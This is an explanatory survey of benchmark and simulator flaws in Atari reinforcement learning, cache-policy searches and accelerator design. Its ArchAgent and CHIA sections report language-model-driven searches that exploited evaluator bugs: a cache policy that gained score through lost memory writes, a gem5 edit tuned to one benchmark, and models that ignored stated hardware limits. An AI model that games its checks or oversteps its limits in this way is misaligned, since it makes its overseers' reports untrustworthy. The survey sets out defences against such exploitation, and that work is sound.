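Randomness exposes agents that ignore the screen, but it gives much less protection against bugs that agents can reach by responding to it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s on eight Atari games, and it found such a bug in Q\*bert. In each round, the program made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, let each copy play one game, and averaged the 50 best to produce the next network.

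In one of three training runs on Q\*bert, the network learned to complete the first level and then hop from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game did this.

They tested the final network from each run in 30 games. The run that found the bug averaged 263,242 points, against 16,673 and 5,137 for the other two. Its standard deviation was 433,050 because the network scored nearly a million points in each of eight games and poorly in the other 22. Those eight games account for almost the whole average. Someone who watched only two or three games could easily have missed the bug, and the average alone doesn't show that the network usually scored poorly.

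Every test game began with a random wait of up to 30 steps, and the network still triggered the bug in about a quarter of them. The paper does not report a test with sticky actions, which might make the bug harder to trigger. Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game in which agents can exploit bugs with perfectly timed actions. Noise can make exploits in robot simulators not worth attempting, but it may not do so here, because a failed attempt loses few points compared with the million gained from a success. If ordinary play earns 10,000 points, a network that triggers the bug in 1% of its games doubles its average.

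Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. The bug seems to belong to the game rather than the emulator, so exploiting it is a good strategy for a player who wants only the highest score, but it makes the score a misleading measure of general skill. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also saw a Q\*bert agent jump off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, which replaced the one the agent had lost, and the agent kept repeating the move. Like the boat that circled the lagoon, this agent exploited the scoring rule rather than a bug.

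Other faults make good agents look worse. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the score in Asterix rolls over to zero at one million, which ALE reports as a reward of minus one million. An agent that reached 1,050,000 points would be recorded with 50,000, behind a weaker agent that stopped at 900,000. They noticed because their agent's scores kept collapsing while it played almost perfectly. No legitimate reward in the 61 games they tested was below −1,000, so they suggest watching for large negative rewards and ignoring them. In BattleZone, the emulator sometimes got stuck in a state where even 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game.

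### What counts as the same test

Even without a bug, two Atari scores may not be comparable. Rerunning rivals' agents took so much computing that researchers often copied the results from earlier papers, which had used different rules. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that training one agent on every game would take more than a year on a single graphics processor.

The time limit alone could change a score sixfold. Some papers stopped a game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A limit also hides differences between strong agents, because they all survive until the end and collect about the same number of points. Toromanoff and colleagues consider a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to earn that much in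 30 minutes.

Papers also differed on when a training game ended. Some ended it at the first lost life, which gives the agent a direct signal that dying is bad, while others continued until the agent had lost all its lives. Some offered only the joystick actions that have an effect in that game, so the agent didn't have to learn which ones were useless. Starting positions differed too. An agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over from a human halfway through.

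The amount of training matters at least as much. Early experiments trained every agent for a fixed number of games, which favoured agents that learned quickly, because they survived longer and so got more training from each game. Later papers generally counted frames instead, often 200 million, or about 38 days of continuous play. This figure can also be ambiguous, because an agent that chooses an action once every four frames makes only 50 million decisions in that time, and not every paper specified whether it was counting frames or decisions.

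Toromanoff and colleagues trained one algorithm both with a single copy playing the game and with ten copies playing at once. The number of learning steps was the same, but the ten copies supplied about six times as many frames. With this extra practice, the score rose from 28,015 to 274,491 in Asterix and from 7,385 to 24,183 in Space Invaders. A reader who compared only the learning steps would have credited the algorithm with the difference.

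Finally, many researchers tested an agent repeatedly during training and reported its best version. This tends to overstate performance, an effect known as the optimiser's curse, and hides instability. In Centipede, Sarsa reached a high score early in training and then lost most of its skill. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average of the last 100 training games at several fixed points, which would reveal the collapse.

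### How far one protocol moved the scores

Toromanoff and colleagues combined these recommendations with their own in a protocol called SABER. It requires sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and gives the agent no signal when a life is lost. A game may last up to 100 hours but stops after five minutes without a reward, so it ends if the emulator freezes.

They then retested Rainbow, a leading agent that added six improvements to DQN, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's median score across the games was 4.20% under the original rules and 2.61% when they applied the rules of Machado and colleagues but kept the 30-minute limit. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that the six improvements added over DQN when both agents played under the same rules.

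This comparison changed several rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. The retest also used a new implementation of Rainbow and, for most games, a single random seed. But on the 14 games with five seeds, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points, far less than the drop.

The same study introduced a successor, Rainbow-IQN, and tested both agents with different time limits:

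| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
| None (SABER) | 2.83% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN is ahead in every row. But if one paper tested Rainbow-IQN with a 5-minute limit and another tested Rainbow with a 30-minute limit, they would report identical medians. Without a time limit, Rainbow scores slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN does with a 30-minute limit.

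The choice of human baseline matters even more. Most earlier papers compared agents with a player whom Toromanoff and colleagues describe as a beginner. On that scale, where the beginner scores 100%, the original Rainbow's median was about 200% and the median world record is about 4,400%. These figures describe agents from the 2010s, but the problem continued. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) reports SABER scores for a dozen algorithms, from DQN to MuZero, alongside the number of training frames each one used. Readers can therefore see how much the amount of training differed, but a shared scale does not show that the agents played under the same rules.

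### Version numbers

OpenAI's Gym, a library that gave many reinforcement-learning tasks a common interface, addressed part of this problem by numbering the versions of its environments. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) explains that results from before and after a change to an environment would otherwise be incomparable. Gymnasium, its maintained successor, kept the rule that any change to an environment's behaviour should raise its version number (*Gymnasium*, 2024). A researcher who wants to compare a new method on version 5 with an old method tested on version 4 should therefore rerun the old method on version 5.

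A small change to an environment needs a new version number because it can make old and new scores incomparable. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that one robot's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 while its right foot had 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9. A controller trained on version 4 may have learned to favour the foot with more grip, and its score is for a different task from walking on feet with equal grip. The same release corrected a reward for staying "healthy" that the environment had given at every step, even when the robot was unhealthy.

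An environment's behaviour can stay the same when its version number changes. HalfCheetah, the task with the cartwheels, behaves identically in versions 4 and 5, according to the Farama Foundation, so old scores remain usable. Behaviour can also change within a version, because the environment depends on other software. Version 3 of the four-legged Ant reportedly registered every contact force as zero with some newer releases of the library that connected it to MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation advises using an older release for results that involve those forces.

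The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists two standard versions of each Atari game. Version 5 uses sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 and holds each action for four frames. "NoFrameskip-v4" has no sticky actions and lets the agent act on every frame. The maintainers call NoFrameskip-v4 the most popular version. SLM Lab's *Changelog*, from another reinforcement-learning library, also reports that most benchmarks still use version 4 settings without sticky actions. The Farama Foundation encourages researchers to keep the default stickiness, report it, and check the settings before comparing training curves.

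Even version 5 departs from SABER, because it offers a reduced set of actions unless the user asks for all 18. Users can also switch off sticky actions without changing the environment's name, so two papers can report "Breakout-v5" scores obtained under different rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends saving the full configuration, code version, random seed and environment version with every run.

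## A cache policy that made memory writes disappear

Processor designers use simulators to evaluate hardware that does not exist yet. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for better ways to manage a processor's cache. One of its designs appeared to beat the best published method by 3 to 4%, but only because the simulator was discarding some of the data that programs wrote to memory.

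### Caches and recorded programs

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so chips keep copies of recently used data in small, fast on-chip memories called caches. The single-core system in the ArchAgent study had a 48 KiB first-level data cache, a 512 KiB second-level cache and a 2 MiB last-level cache. Data moves between them in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes long.

A full cache has to discard one line to make room for another, and its replacement policy determines which. The classic policy, least recently used (LRU), discards the line that has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, a policy from 2022, predicts when the program will next need each line and discards the one whose predicted use is furthest away. Some policies also let a line bypass the cache if the program seems unlikely to need it again.

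When a program changes a value, the processor usually changes only the copy in the nearest cache and marks that cache line as "dirty". Main memory still holds the old value, so the dirty line is the only correct copy until it reaches memory. As newer data pushes the line out of each cache, it moves down a level, until the last-level cache writes it to memory.

Architects often measure performance in instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions a processor completes in one tick of its clock. A better replacement policy raises IPC because the processor spends less time waiting for memory.

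ChampSim, a simulator widely used in cache research, estimates instructions per cycle (IPC) from traces. A trace is a recording of the instructions a program executed and the memory addresses it used. ChampSim replays the trace and calculates how long each step would take on the simulated processor. It doesn't compute the program's results, because the trace already fixes which instruction comes next, so the replay can't produce a wrong answer.

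### The ArchAgent search

Gupta and colleagues connected ChampSim to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs by evolution. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores, includes some of them in a prompt, and has a language model write a new version. The team used two Gemini 2.5 models and gave them Mockingjay's source code as a starting point. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the last-level cache's replacement policy but no other part of ChampSim.

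The team prompted the models to act as an expert computer architect and win the Cache Replacement Championship, a research contest last held in 2017. The team limited the policy to 48 KB of its own records and threatened disqualification for exceeding this. A 2 MiB cache holds 32,768 lines of 64 bytes, so the limit allows an average of 12 bits per line.

The single-core search used 19 memory-intensive benchmarks from SPEC 2006, a standard collection of test programs. For each benchmark, the evaluator divided the IPC under the new policy by the IPC under LRU. The score was the geometric mean of these ratios:

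score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₉)^(1/19)

After 18 days, the search produced a valid design called Policy31. It was 12.2% faster than LRU without prefetching (loading data before the program uses it) and 8.0% faster with it. Mockingjay's figures were 11.4% and 7.0%, so Policy31 was 0.7% faster than Mockingjay without prefetching (1.122/1.114) and 0.9% faster with it (1.080/1.070). Such small margins are normal in this field. Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor, Hawkeye, by 1.6% and 1.2%.

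### How Policy12 lost its writes

Policy12, a design from the team's early experiments, seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it. These leads were more than four times those of Policy31, and they arose as follows:

1. ChampSim does not support write bypassing in the last-level cache. When a dirty line arrives from the level above, the policy has to find room for it.
2. The only check on this rule was an assertion, a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false. The compiler removes this assertion when it builds ChampSim with optimisations enabled, as the team had done for speed.
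3. Policy12 let some writes bypass the cache anyway. ChampSim did not pass them on to memory, so they vanished.
4. Each lost write raised the score in two ways. The cache kept a line that it would otherwise have discarded, and memory had one less write to perform.

The team could not easily do without the optimised build. Simulating one billion instructions could take more than 12 hours, a rate of about 23,000 instructions per second. A real 4 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle would run the same number in a quarter of a second.

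On a real chip, lost writes would soon cause errors. If a program changes an account balance from 30 to 70 and the cache loses the write, the program will get 30 when it next reads the balance from memory and continue with the wrong figure. ChampSim doesn't track the values stored in memory, so a lost write can't cause this kind of error. The simulator only accounts for the time the read takes, then moves on to the next recorded instruction.

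Bypassing a write can be legitimate, because a real cache could send the line straight to memory. That would still leave room for more useful data, but it would not remove the memory traffic. Some of Policy12's gain might therefore survive in a corrected simulator. Gupta and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from the freed space and how much from the missing traffic.

They call the episode a "simulator escape". Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CHIA* as reward hacking, although the team did want to improve IPC and the fault lay in the simulator. Neither paper explains what first made the researchers suspicious. The size of the lead was only a weak clue. New replacement policies typically improve on earlier ones by 1 to 3%, so a lead of 3% would have been impressive but believable.

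### Counting the writes

A running count of writes would have exposed Policy12. The check below is a sketch, not something the ArchAgent team built. If the cache starts empty, every write that reaches it must either change a line that is already dirty or make a line dirty. Every line that becomes dirty must later go to memory or still be in the cache when the run ends. This gives two equations:

writes arriving = writes to dirty lines + lines made dirty

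lines made dirty = lines written to memory + dirty lines left in the cache

It would not be enough to compare the writes entering the cache with those leaving it, because several writes to the same line merge into one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Count at the end of a run | Valid policy | Policy that loses one write in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Writes arriving | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
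| Writes to dirty lines | 600,000 | 540,000 |
| Lines made dirty | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Lines written to memory | 380,000 | 340,000 |
| Dirty lines left in the cache | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Missing writes | 0 | 100,000 |

For the faulty policy, the first equation is off by 100,000, so the evaluator can reject the candidate regardless of its IPC. The second equation still balances, but it would fail for a policy that lost dirty lines while discarding them.

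This check needs only a few additions per write. It must be ordinary code so that an optimised build keeps it, and it must be somewhere the optimiser can't edit. The team could also have built a second copy of ChampSim with assertions enabled and briefly run each new leading policy in it. The original assertion would then have stopped Policy12 at its first bypassed write.

Counting writes checks only one quantity, just as an energy check on a simulated robot does. It would miss a policy that gained speed because the simulator underestimated the time some kind of access takes.

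### Limits that the models ignored

The language models sometimes ignored the written instructions as well. Gupta and colleagues report designs that were unrealistic as hardware, broke the contest's limits or were too complicated to understand. The team made the wording firmer and penalised the scores of long programs. They also added an automatic check that discarded candidates with too many lines of code. This made the designs easier to explain and reduced the manual work of estimating their hardware cost.

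But code length is a poor measure of hardware size, because one line of C++ can declare a table with a million entries. The team had no automatic way to calculate how much on-chip storage a policy would need, so they relied on the prompt and checked the final candidates by hand.

A follow-up project, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), automated part of this check. It searched for prefetchers, the circuits that load data in advance, at all three cache levels. Each candidate had to include a function that calculated the design's storage in bytes, and the evaluator rejected any design above the limit for its level. The final first-level prefetcher used 31.1 KB of the 32 KB allowed.

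This check would stop an oversized design that reported its size correctly, but a candidate could still pass by leaving a table out of its total. A checker that measured storage directly from the source code would prevent that. Gonzalez and colleagues used language models to review the size calculations afterwards and inspected the final design by hand. None of these storage checks would have stopped Policy12, because losing a write takes no extra storage.

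### Short searches and long tests

The contest's rules required one billion instructions per benchmark, but the ArchAgent search used at most 100 million so that each simulation would finish within an hour. The team used the full length only to test finished designs, and found that gains in short runs did not always carry over to long ones. For example, a program might spend its first 100 million instructions building a table and the rest searching it, and a policy that suits the first phase may not suit the second.

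Testing on a longer run can reveal this, but only if the search has not already used that run. In a separate experiment, ArchAgent adjusted 13 constants in Policy31 for each benchmark and beat Mockingjay by about 2.4%. The aim was to show how a finished chip could adapt to a particular program. The search and the final test used the same one-billion-instruction traces, so the result does not show whether the settings would still work when the program gets different input.

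Gonzalez and colleagues used shorter runs for their search too, with 60 million instructions per single-core trace against 200 million in the final test. Simulating several cores was slower still, so for part of the search they substituted a single core with limited memory bandwidth. The final design beat BertiGO, the winner of a 2026 prefetching contest, by 2 percentage points on that single-core setup. On multi-core systems it lost by about 1.5%, which left an overall lead of 0.3%. The researchers attribute the weak multi-core result to adding multi-core tests only in the last stage of the search.

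Short tests can be accurate. Cui and colleagues had a language model rearrange a processor's circuits so that it could run at a higher clock speed. The change lowered instructions per cycle (IPC) by 3.20% on small benchmarks and by 3.28% on a test of more than 25 trillion instructions.

A longer test would not have exposed Policy12, because the simulator would have gone on losing writes for as long as it ran.

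### Hardware budgets and unseen programs

In *Agentic Architect*, Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026) built stricter checks into a similar search. They also used ChampSim, but had Claude Opus 5 write the candidates. Before each search, they fixed the simulator, workloads, scoring rule and hardware budget, so every candidate in that search ran under the same conditions.

Each candidate had to list the size and layout of every table it added. CACTI, a program that models memory circuits, used this list to estimate the tables' area and power. In the main experiments, the evaluator checked each design before simulation and rejected any that exceeded the starting design's area or power by more than 30%. Rejected candidates received a negative score and an explanation that the model could use in its next attempt.

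The budget stops a search from improving performance simply by adding storage, which Kypriotis and colleagues warn would otherwise happen. But the candidate still supplies the list, so a table missing from it would not count toward the budget. Meeting the budget also does not show that the circuit can run at the intended clock speed.

The researchers searched on 58 traces and kept another 155 for the final test. Those included all 45 traces recorded from Google's workloads. They evolved one policy from Mockingjay, called EVO-MJ, and another from plain LRU, called EVO-LRU. The table shows how much faster each policy was than LRU on a single core:

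| Policy | 58 search traces | 155 held-out traces | All 213 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 5.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| EVO-MJ | 6.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| EVO-LRU | 4.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

On the search traces, EVO-MJ was slightly ahead of Mockingjay and EVO-LRU was last. But EVO-LRU came first on the held-out traces, so anyone who chose between the two new designs by their search scores would have picked the weaker one.

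EVO-LRU's overall lead depends heavily on the Google traces, where Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than LRU and EVO-LRU was only 1.3% slower. Without those traces, Mockingjay was 6.4% faster than LRU and EVO-LRU was 5.7% faster. EVO-LRU is therefore more consistent across workloads, but it isn't better on all of them.

Kypriotis and colleagues also tested the final designs on one billion instructions, five times as many as in the search. They dropped one program, 607.cactuBSSN_s, from the search because the choice of replacement policy affected it in short runs but not in long ones. Leaving it in could have rewarded designs for a gain that disappears in longer runs.

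These precautions would not have caught Policy12. Its defect needed no extra area and would have worked on held-out traces, because those programs also write to memory. EVO-MJ is unlikely to have gained this way, since it leaves Mockingjay's handling of writes unchanged. EVO-LRU bypasses an arriving line if it assigns that line a lower value than the lines already in the cache, and the paper does not specify whether this applies to writes. That omission is not evidence of a fault, but counting writes would show whether there is one.

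### Testing the design as a circuit

A more thorough test runs real programs on a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the chip, which specifies what every part of the circuit does on each clock cycle. The simulated processor stores and reads actual values, so if the cache loses a write, a later read returns the wrong value, and the program may crash or print a wrong answer. Policy12 would almost certainly have failed such a test.

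Gupta and colleagues suggest FireSim, which runs RTL designs on reconfigurable chips known as FPGAs. Once a design is on an FPGA, it runs much faster than in ChampSim, so researchers can test whole programs instead of short extracts. But someone first has to translate the policy from C++ into RTL, and preparing the FPGA can take hours. Both steps greatly slow a search that tries thousands of designs.

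CHIA, Cui and colleagues' framework, lets researchers connect language models to simulators, FireSim and chip-design tools. In one experiment, a model added new instructions to an open-source processor called BOOM, which then ran all 25.5 trillion instructions of a SPEC 2006 test. CHIA can also keep the models and the tests in separate software containers, so that a model cannot alter the tests. This separation alone would not have stopped Policy12, because AlphaEvolve wrote the policy in the place provided, without tampering with ChampSim, and ChampSim handled it wrongly.

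Another approach is to make a fast simulator match the circuit more closely. Cui and colleagues had a model edit gem5, a popular processor simulator, until its timing agreed with BOOM's RTL. This was also an automated search with a score, and it produced a false gain. In one version, the model made gem5 stop adding a time penalty for branch mispredictions after a set number of them, chosen to suit the inner loop of one training benchmark. In the same version, agreement on Wikisort, a held-out program, became much worse.

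*BOOMerang* (Hermida-Rivera, Toubes and colleagues, 2026) improved this process with a broader set of training programs. At first, agreement improved on the training programs but stalled on the hidden ones. Adding 50 benchmarks that models had written to expose errors did not help. Agreement on the hidden programs improved substantially only when the team added longer, more varied programs that resembled them. The final search took two days, cost about $1,560 in model fees, and brought gem5's IPC to within 3% of the circuit's on average.

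An average error of 3% is larger than Policy31's lead of less than 1%. If the simulator makes the same error for two policies, much of it cancels in the comparison, but the average doesn't show whether the errors are the same. A simulator can also match existing designs well and still be inaccurate for a new policy that does something none of them did.

BOOMerang's second stage translates new features from gem5 into RTL, which allows a much stronger check. Of 73 features that raised IPC in gem5, language models translated 72 successfully. Nearly half of the 73 had a bug at first, and running the designs on increasingly demanding programs exposed the bugs. The most common ones affected reads that partly overlapped a recent write. Replaying a trace could not have shown that a read returned the wrong data, because a replayed trace has no data values.

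Each translation cost an average of $110 in model fees, but the computing cost far more. Translating and testing the features took 330,301 core-hours, or about 4,500 per feature, and nearly 10,000 hours on FPGAs. ArchAgent's short runs took at most an hour for each of 19 benchmarks, with and without prefetching, or about 38 core-hours per candidate. A team could therefore score roughly 120 candidates in ChampSim with the core-hours used to translate and test one feature. It makes sense to count writes during the search and save the RTL test for the leading designs.

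The RTL test can also reveal that a feature needs a slower clock. A processor's speed is its IPC multiplied by its clock frequency, so such a feature can lower performance even if it raises IPC. Hermida-Rivera and colleagues estimated the clock speed of all 72 translated features and found that only 20 made the processor faster overall. Some of the others could be repaired. One design raised IPC by 34% but contained a path too long for the clock, and adding a cycle to that path lowered IPC by only 0.7%. Another raised IPC by 2.5% by using a branch prediction in the same cycle that produced it, but giving the circuit the extra cycle it needed lowered IPC by 7.7%.

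## Accelerator searches that propose designs nobody can build

ArchAgent rewrote one part of a processor, but other searches set the dimensions of a whole chip. This chip is often an accelerator, a chip specialised for one kind of work, such as running neural networks. Many combinations of dimensions cannot produce a working chip, and a search that relies on a learned predictor can wrongly rank some of them as the best designs.

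### Why many combinations fail

A neural-network accelerator spreads its arithmetic over a grid of processing elements, small units that multiply and add numbers. It stores their data in on-chip memories called buffers. Its dataflow determines which data stay in place while the rest move. One common style keeps the network's weights inside the processing elements, and another keeps the partial results there and moves the weights.

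Designers usually describe a family of such chips with a template and let the search fill in the numbers. *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) uses a template with ten parameters, including the width and height of the grid, the sizes of several memories and the bandwidth to main memory. Each parameter has between 4 and 11 allowed values, for a total of 452,760,000 combinations.

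A design can be infeasible because the chip would be too large, or because the compiler, which translates a neural network into instructions for the chip, can't fit the network's data into the buffers. For example, suppose a compiler always multiplies 64 by 64 blocks of two-byte numbers. The two input blocks and the result take 8 KiB each, or 24 KiB in total, so a processing element with a 16 KiB buffer can't hold them.

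A simple formula can estimate a chip's area, but Kumar and colleagues report that most infeasible designs fail only during compilation or simulation. Feasibility also depends on the neural network the chip runs. Their data contained 7,697 feasible designs for one image-classification network but only 557 for U-Net, which divides an image into regions.

*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) reports a search of a 15-parameter space of GPU designs, in which 2,413 of the 5,021 grid points tried (48%) passed a prescreening step. The paper does not define the prescreening rules. It separately defines a feasible design as one that meets limits on area and on the chip edge available for external connections, and completes the simulation on every workload. The 5,021 points also came from 25 two-parameter slices around chosen designs, so 48% is not an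 estimate of the feasible share of the whole space.

Infeasible designs do harm only if the evaluator accepts them, which can happen when its model leaves out some of the resources they need. In one of Sharan and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent found that the simulator added no area for a larger matrix tile, the block of numbers that a GPU's matrix unit handles at once. Enlarging the tile produced the run's biggest single improvement, cutting the score (where lower is better) by 12%. The modelled area stayed at 698.02 mm², just under the limit of 700.7 mm². A real chip might need extra registers and wiring for a larger tile, in which case part of the gain came from a simulator defect. Sharan and colleagues did not test this.

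### How a search exploits a learned predictor

Engineers often train a surrogate model on accelerators they have already simulated and use it to predict the latency (running time) of new designs. The surrogate's errors tend to be small near the training data and larger elsewhere, where there is no data to correct them.

A search for the lowest predicted latency will therefore tend to pick designs far from the data. Suppose it compares 1,000 designs near the data with 1,000 far from it, and all 2,000 really take 400 ms. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 ms near the data and 50 ms far from it, the lowest prediction will average about 368 ms among the nearby designs and 238 ms among the distant ones, so the search will usually pick a distant design. It would usually pick one even if every distant design really took 500 ms, because the lowest prediction among them would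 still average about 338 ms.

This is another case of the optimiser's curse. The surrogate repeats its errors on every query, so only the simulator or a real chip can correct them.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on their own data. They trained an ordinary surrogate to match logged latencies, searched it for the best designs and simulated them. Many were much slower than the surrogate had predicted. For M4, an object-detection network, the search returned a design that took 1,140 ms, although the training data already contained one that took 780 ms.

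### PRIME's pessimistic surrogate

Their method, PRIME, trains the surrogate to predict high latencies for designs that a search might wrongly favour. It minimises

mean[(f(x) − y)²] − α · mean[f(x⁻)] − β · mean[f(x′)]

Here f is the surrogate's predicted latency. The first term is the ordinary training error on feasible designs x with measured latencies y. The designs x⁻ are adversarial, meaning a search for low predictions has just found them. The designs x′ are known to be infeasible, so they have no measured latency. Because of the minus signs, training can reduce the total by raising predictions for x⁻ and x′. The weights α and β control how strongly it does so.

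Training works as follows:

1. A search algorithm moves 23 candidate designs towards low predicted latency for five steps.
2. The candidate with the lowest prediction becomes the adversarial example x⁻. (The paper's text describes this search as maximising the prediction, but its algorithm listing keeps the lowest, as the method requires.)
3. One training update raises the predictions for x⁻ and for infeasible designs, while fitting the measured latencies of feasible ones.
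4. The cycle repeats, so if the surrogate develops a new false minimum, the search can find it and training can correct it.

To choose α and β, Kumar and colleagues held back the fastest 20% of the logged designs and checked how well each trained surrogate ranked them. They compared rankings because a deliberately pessimistic surrogate can predict latencies that are far too high and still put the designs in the right order. They then simulated the 256 designs that the surrogate rated best and reported the fastest. Every published latency therefore comes from the simulator and doesn't depend on the surrogate's predictions being right.

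The table gives latencies in milliseconds for five of the nine networks, each as the median of five runs. The evolutionary search queried the simulator directly and could use as many feasible designs as PRIME had in its log.

| Network | Best design in the log | Ordinary surrogate | PRIME | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetEdgeTPU | 354 | 411 | 299 | 320 |
| M4 | 780 | 1,140 | 370 | 384 |
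| M6 | 370 | 180 | 131 | 120 |
| U-Net | 1,333 | 763 | 740 | 792 |
| t-RNN decoder | 890 | 136 | 133 | 771 |

Across all nine networks, the ordinary surrogate's designs took about 1.4 times as long as PRIME's. This is good evidence for pessimistic training, since both methods learned from the same log. But on the t-RNN decoder, a speech-recognition network, the ordinary surrogate was within 3% of PRIME and far ahead of the evolutionary search.

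PRIME's lead over the evolutionary search comes mostly from two speech networks, where it leads by factors of 5.8 and 6.6. The published average is a factor of 1.54, but without those two networks it falls to about 1.04, and PRIME loses on two of the remaining seven. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the evolutionary search got stuck on the speech networks because it kept trying infeasible designs. Quadrupling its simulator budget barely helped.

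PRIME's designs were also, on average, 2.46 times as fast as the best logged ones. That baseline is weak, because Kumar and colleagues kept only the slowest feasible designs from their random sample. They wanted the log to resemble data that a team could easily collect, but this choice makes the improvement look larger.

The infeasible designs' own contribution is less clear. Leaving them out of training raised latency on every network, by 17% on M4. But the full method's listed settings for M4 include β = 0, which already gives infeasible designs no weight, so the 17% must have another cause, such as a different α or variation between runs. On MobileNetEdgeTPU, where β was 5, leaving out the infeasible designs raised latency by 8%.

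A chip can also have a low average latency but run one network slowly. PRIME designed a single chip for all nine networks that had an average latency of 384 ms, compared with 519 ms for the evolutionary search's chip, and was about half the size. But U-Net ran 40% slower on PRIME's chip.

### When a wrong model must reverse a ranking

PRIME reduces exploitation in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when exploitation is unavoidable in reinforcement learning. It adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward, but keeps the reward fixed and varies the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward of policy π under transition model T, with later rewards discounted. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and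 π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real world and T′ a simulator, the simulator prefers the policy that is really worse.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies with room to adjust every action probability slightly in any direction. It also assumes that neither model gives every policy the same value and that the models do not rank all policies identically. Under these conditions, the two models are always exploitable. Keeping only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this, because that set still has room for small adjustments.

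The proof looks at how each model's value changes when the policy changes slightly. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies on either side of that change form an exploitable pair. If the set contains no such change, the paper proves that the models must rank all policies identically, which the theorem has ruled out.

The theorem does not cover PRIME's search, which picks from a finite list of chips. Prediction errors there don't necessarily change how designs rank. For example, if no latency prediction is wrong by more than 10 ms, the surrogate can't misorder two designs whose true latencies differ by more than 20 ms. But nobody knows such a limit for designs far from the data. For finite sets of policies, the paper leaves open which conditions guarantee a useful model that is imperfect but safe.

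The theorem also doesn't cover the continuous motion of simulated robots, and it says nothing about the size of a reversal or whether an optimiser would find it. To address size, the paper considers only reversals in which both models see a gap larger than ε. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and defines δ as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states after the same action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if

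1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. Suppose δ is 0.001. Over 10 steps, the rule limits reversals to 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 10, or 1%. Over 100 steps, the limit is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The paper's exact bound is slightly tighter, at 0.089 and 9.0. A small error in each step can therefore matter much more when an agent plans further ahead.

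### Rejection, penalties and restricted encodings

An accelerator search can reject infeasible designs, lower their scores, or describe designs in a way that cannot express them.

Rejection uses a *legality check*, which discards any candidate that breaks a hard rule, however good its score. The area and power limits in the Agentic Architect cache searches worked this way. In Sharan and colleagues' system, the evaluator marks an oversized chip as infeasible and gives a reason, and a separate program rescores the design the agent chooses. A plain rejection doesn't show which change would help, so a search surrounded by infeasible designs may make no progress.

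Designers can also change a rejection rule without retraining the surrogate model. Kumar and colleagues reused a surrogate trained with a 29 mm² limit and discarded every proposed design above 18 mm². The best remaining design took 315 ms, compared with 329 ms for the best design from an evolutionary search restarted under the new limit.

A penalty gives the search more guidance, because a chip that is slightly too large scores better than one that is far too large. But a weak penalty makes it worthwhile to break the rule. Suppose the fastest legal chip takes 300 ms, and exceeding the area limit by *e* mm² saves 6*e* − 0.2*e*² ms, up to a maximum of 45 ms. The search minimises latency plus a fixed penalty for each excess mm²:

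| Penalty per excess mm² | Excess area chosen | Latency | Latency plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 15 mm² | 255 ms | 255 ms |
| 2 ms | 10 mm² | 260 ms | 280 ms |
| 4 ms | 5 mm² | 275 ms | 295 ms |
| 6 ms | 0 mm² | 300 ms | 300 ms |

A penalty of 4 ms still produces an illegal chip. The penalty has to match the time saved by the first small increase in area beyond the limit, which the designer rarely knows in advance. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess, *e*, doesn't solve the problem, because it is close to zero near the limit. With a penalty of *e*² ms, the search would choose a chip 2.5 mm² too large. Multiplying that penalty by ten would still leave the chip 0.3 mm² too large.

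*AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its comparison of a language-model agent with DOSA, an earlier method that improves accelerators in many small numerical steps. The agent could choose buffers only between 1 and 2,048 KB, so without the same limit DOSA could have won with buffers the agent was not allowed to use. The researchers held DOSA to that range by adding a steep penalty with squared and cubed terms, followed by a projection step that removes any small excess the penalty leaves by forcing values back within bounds.

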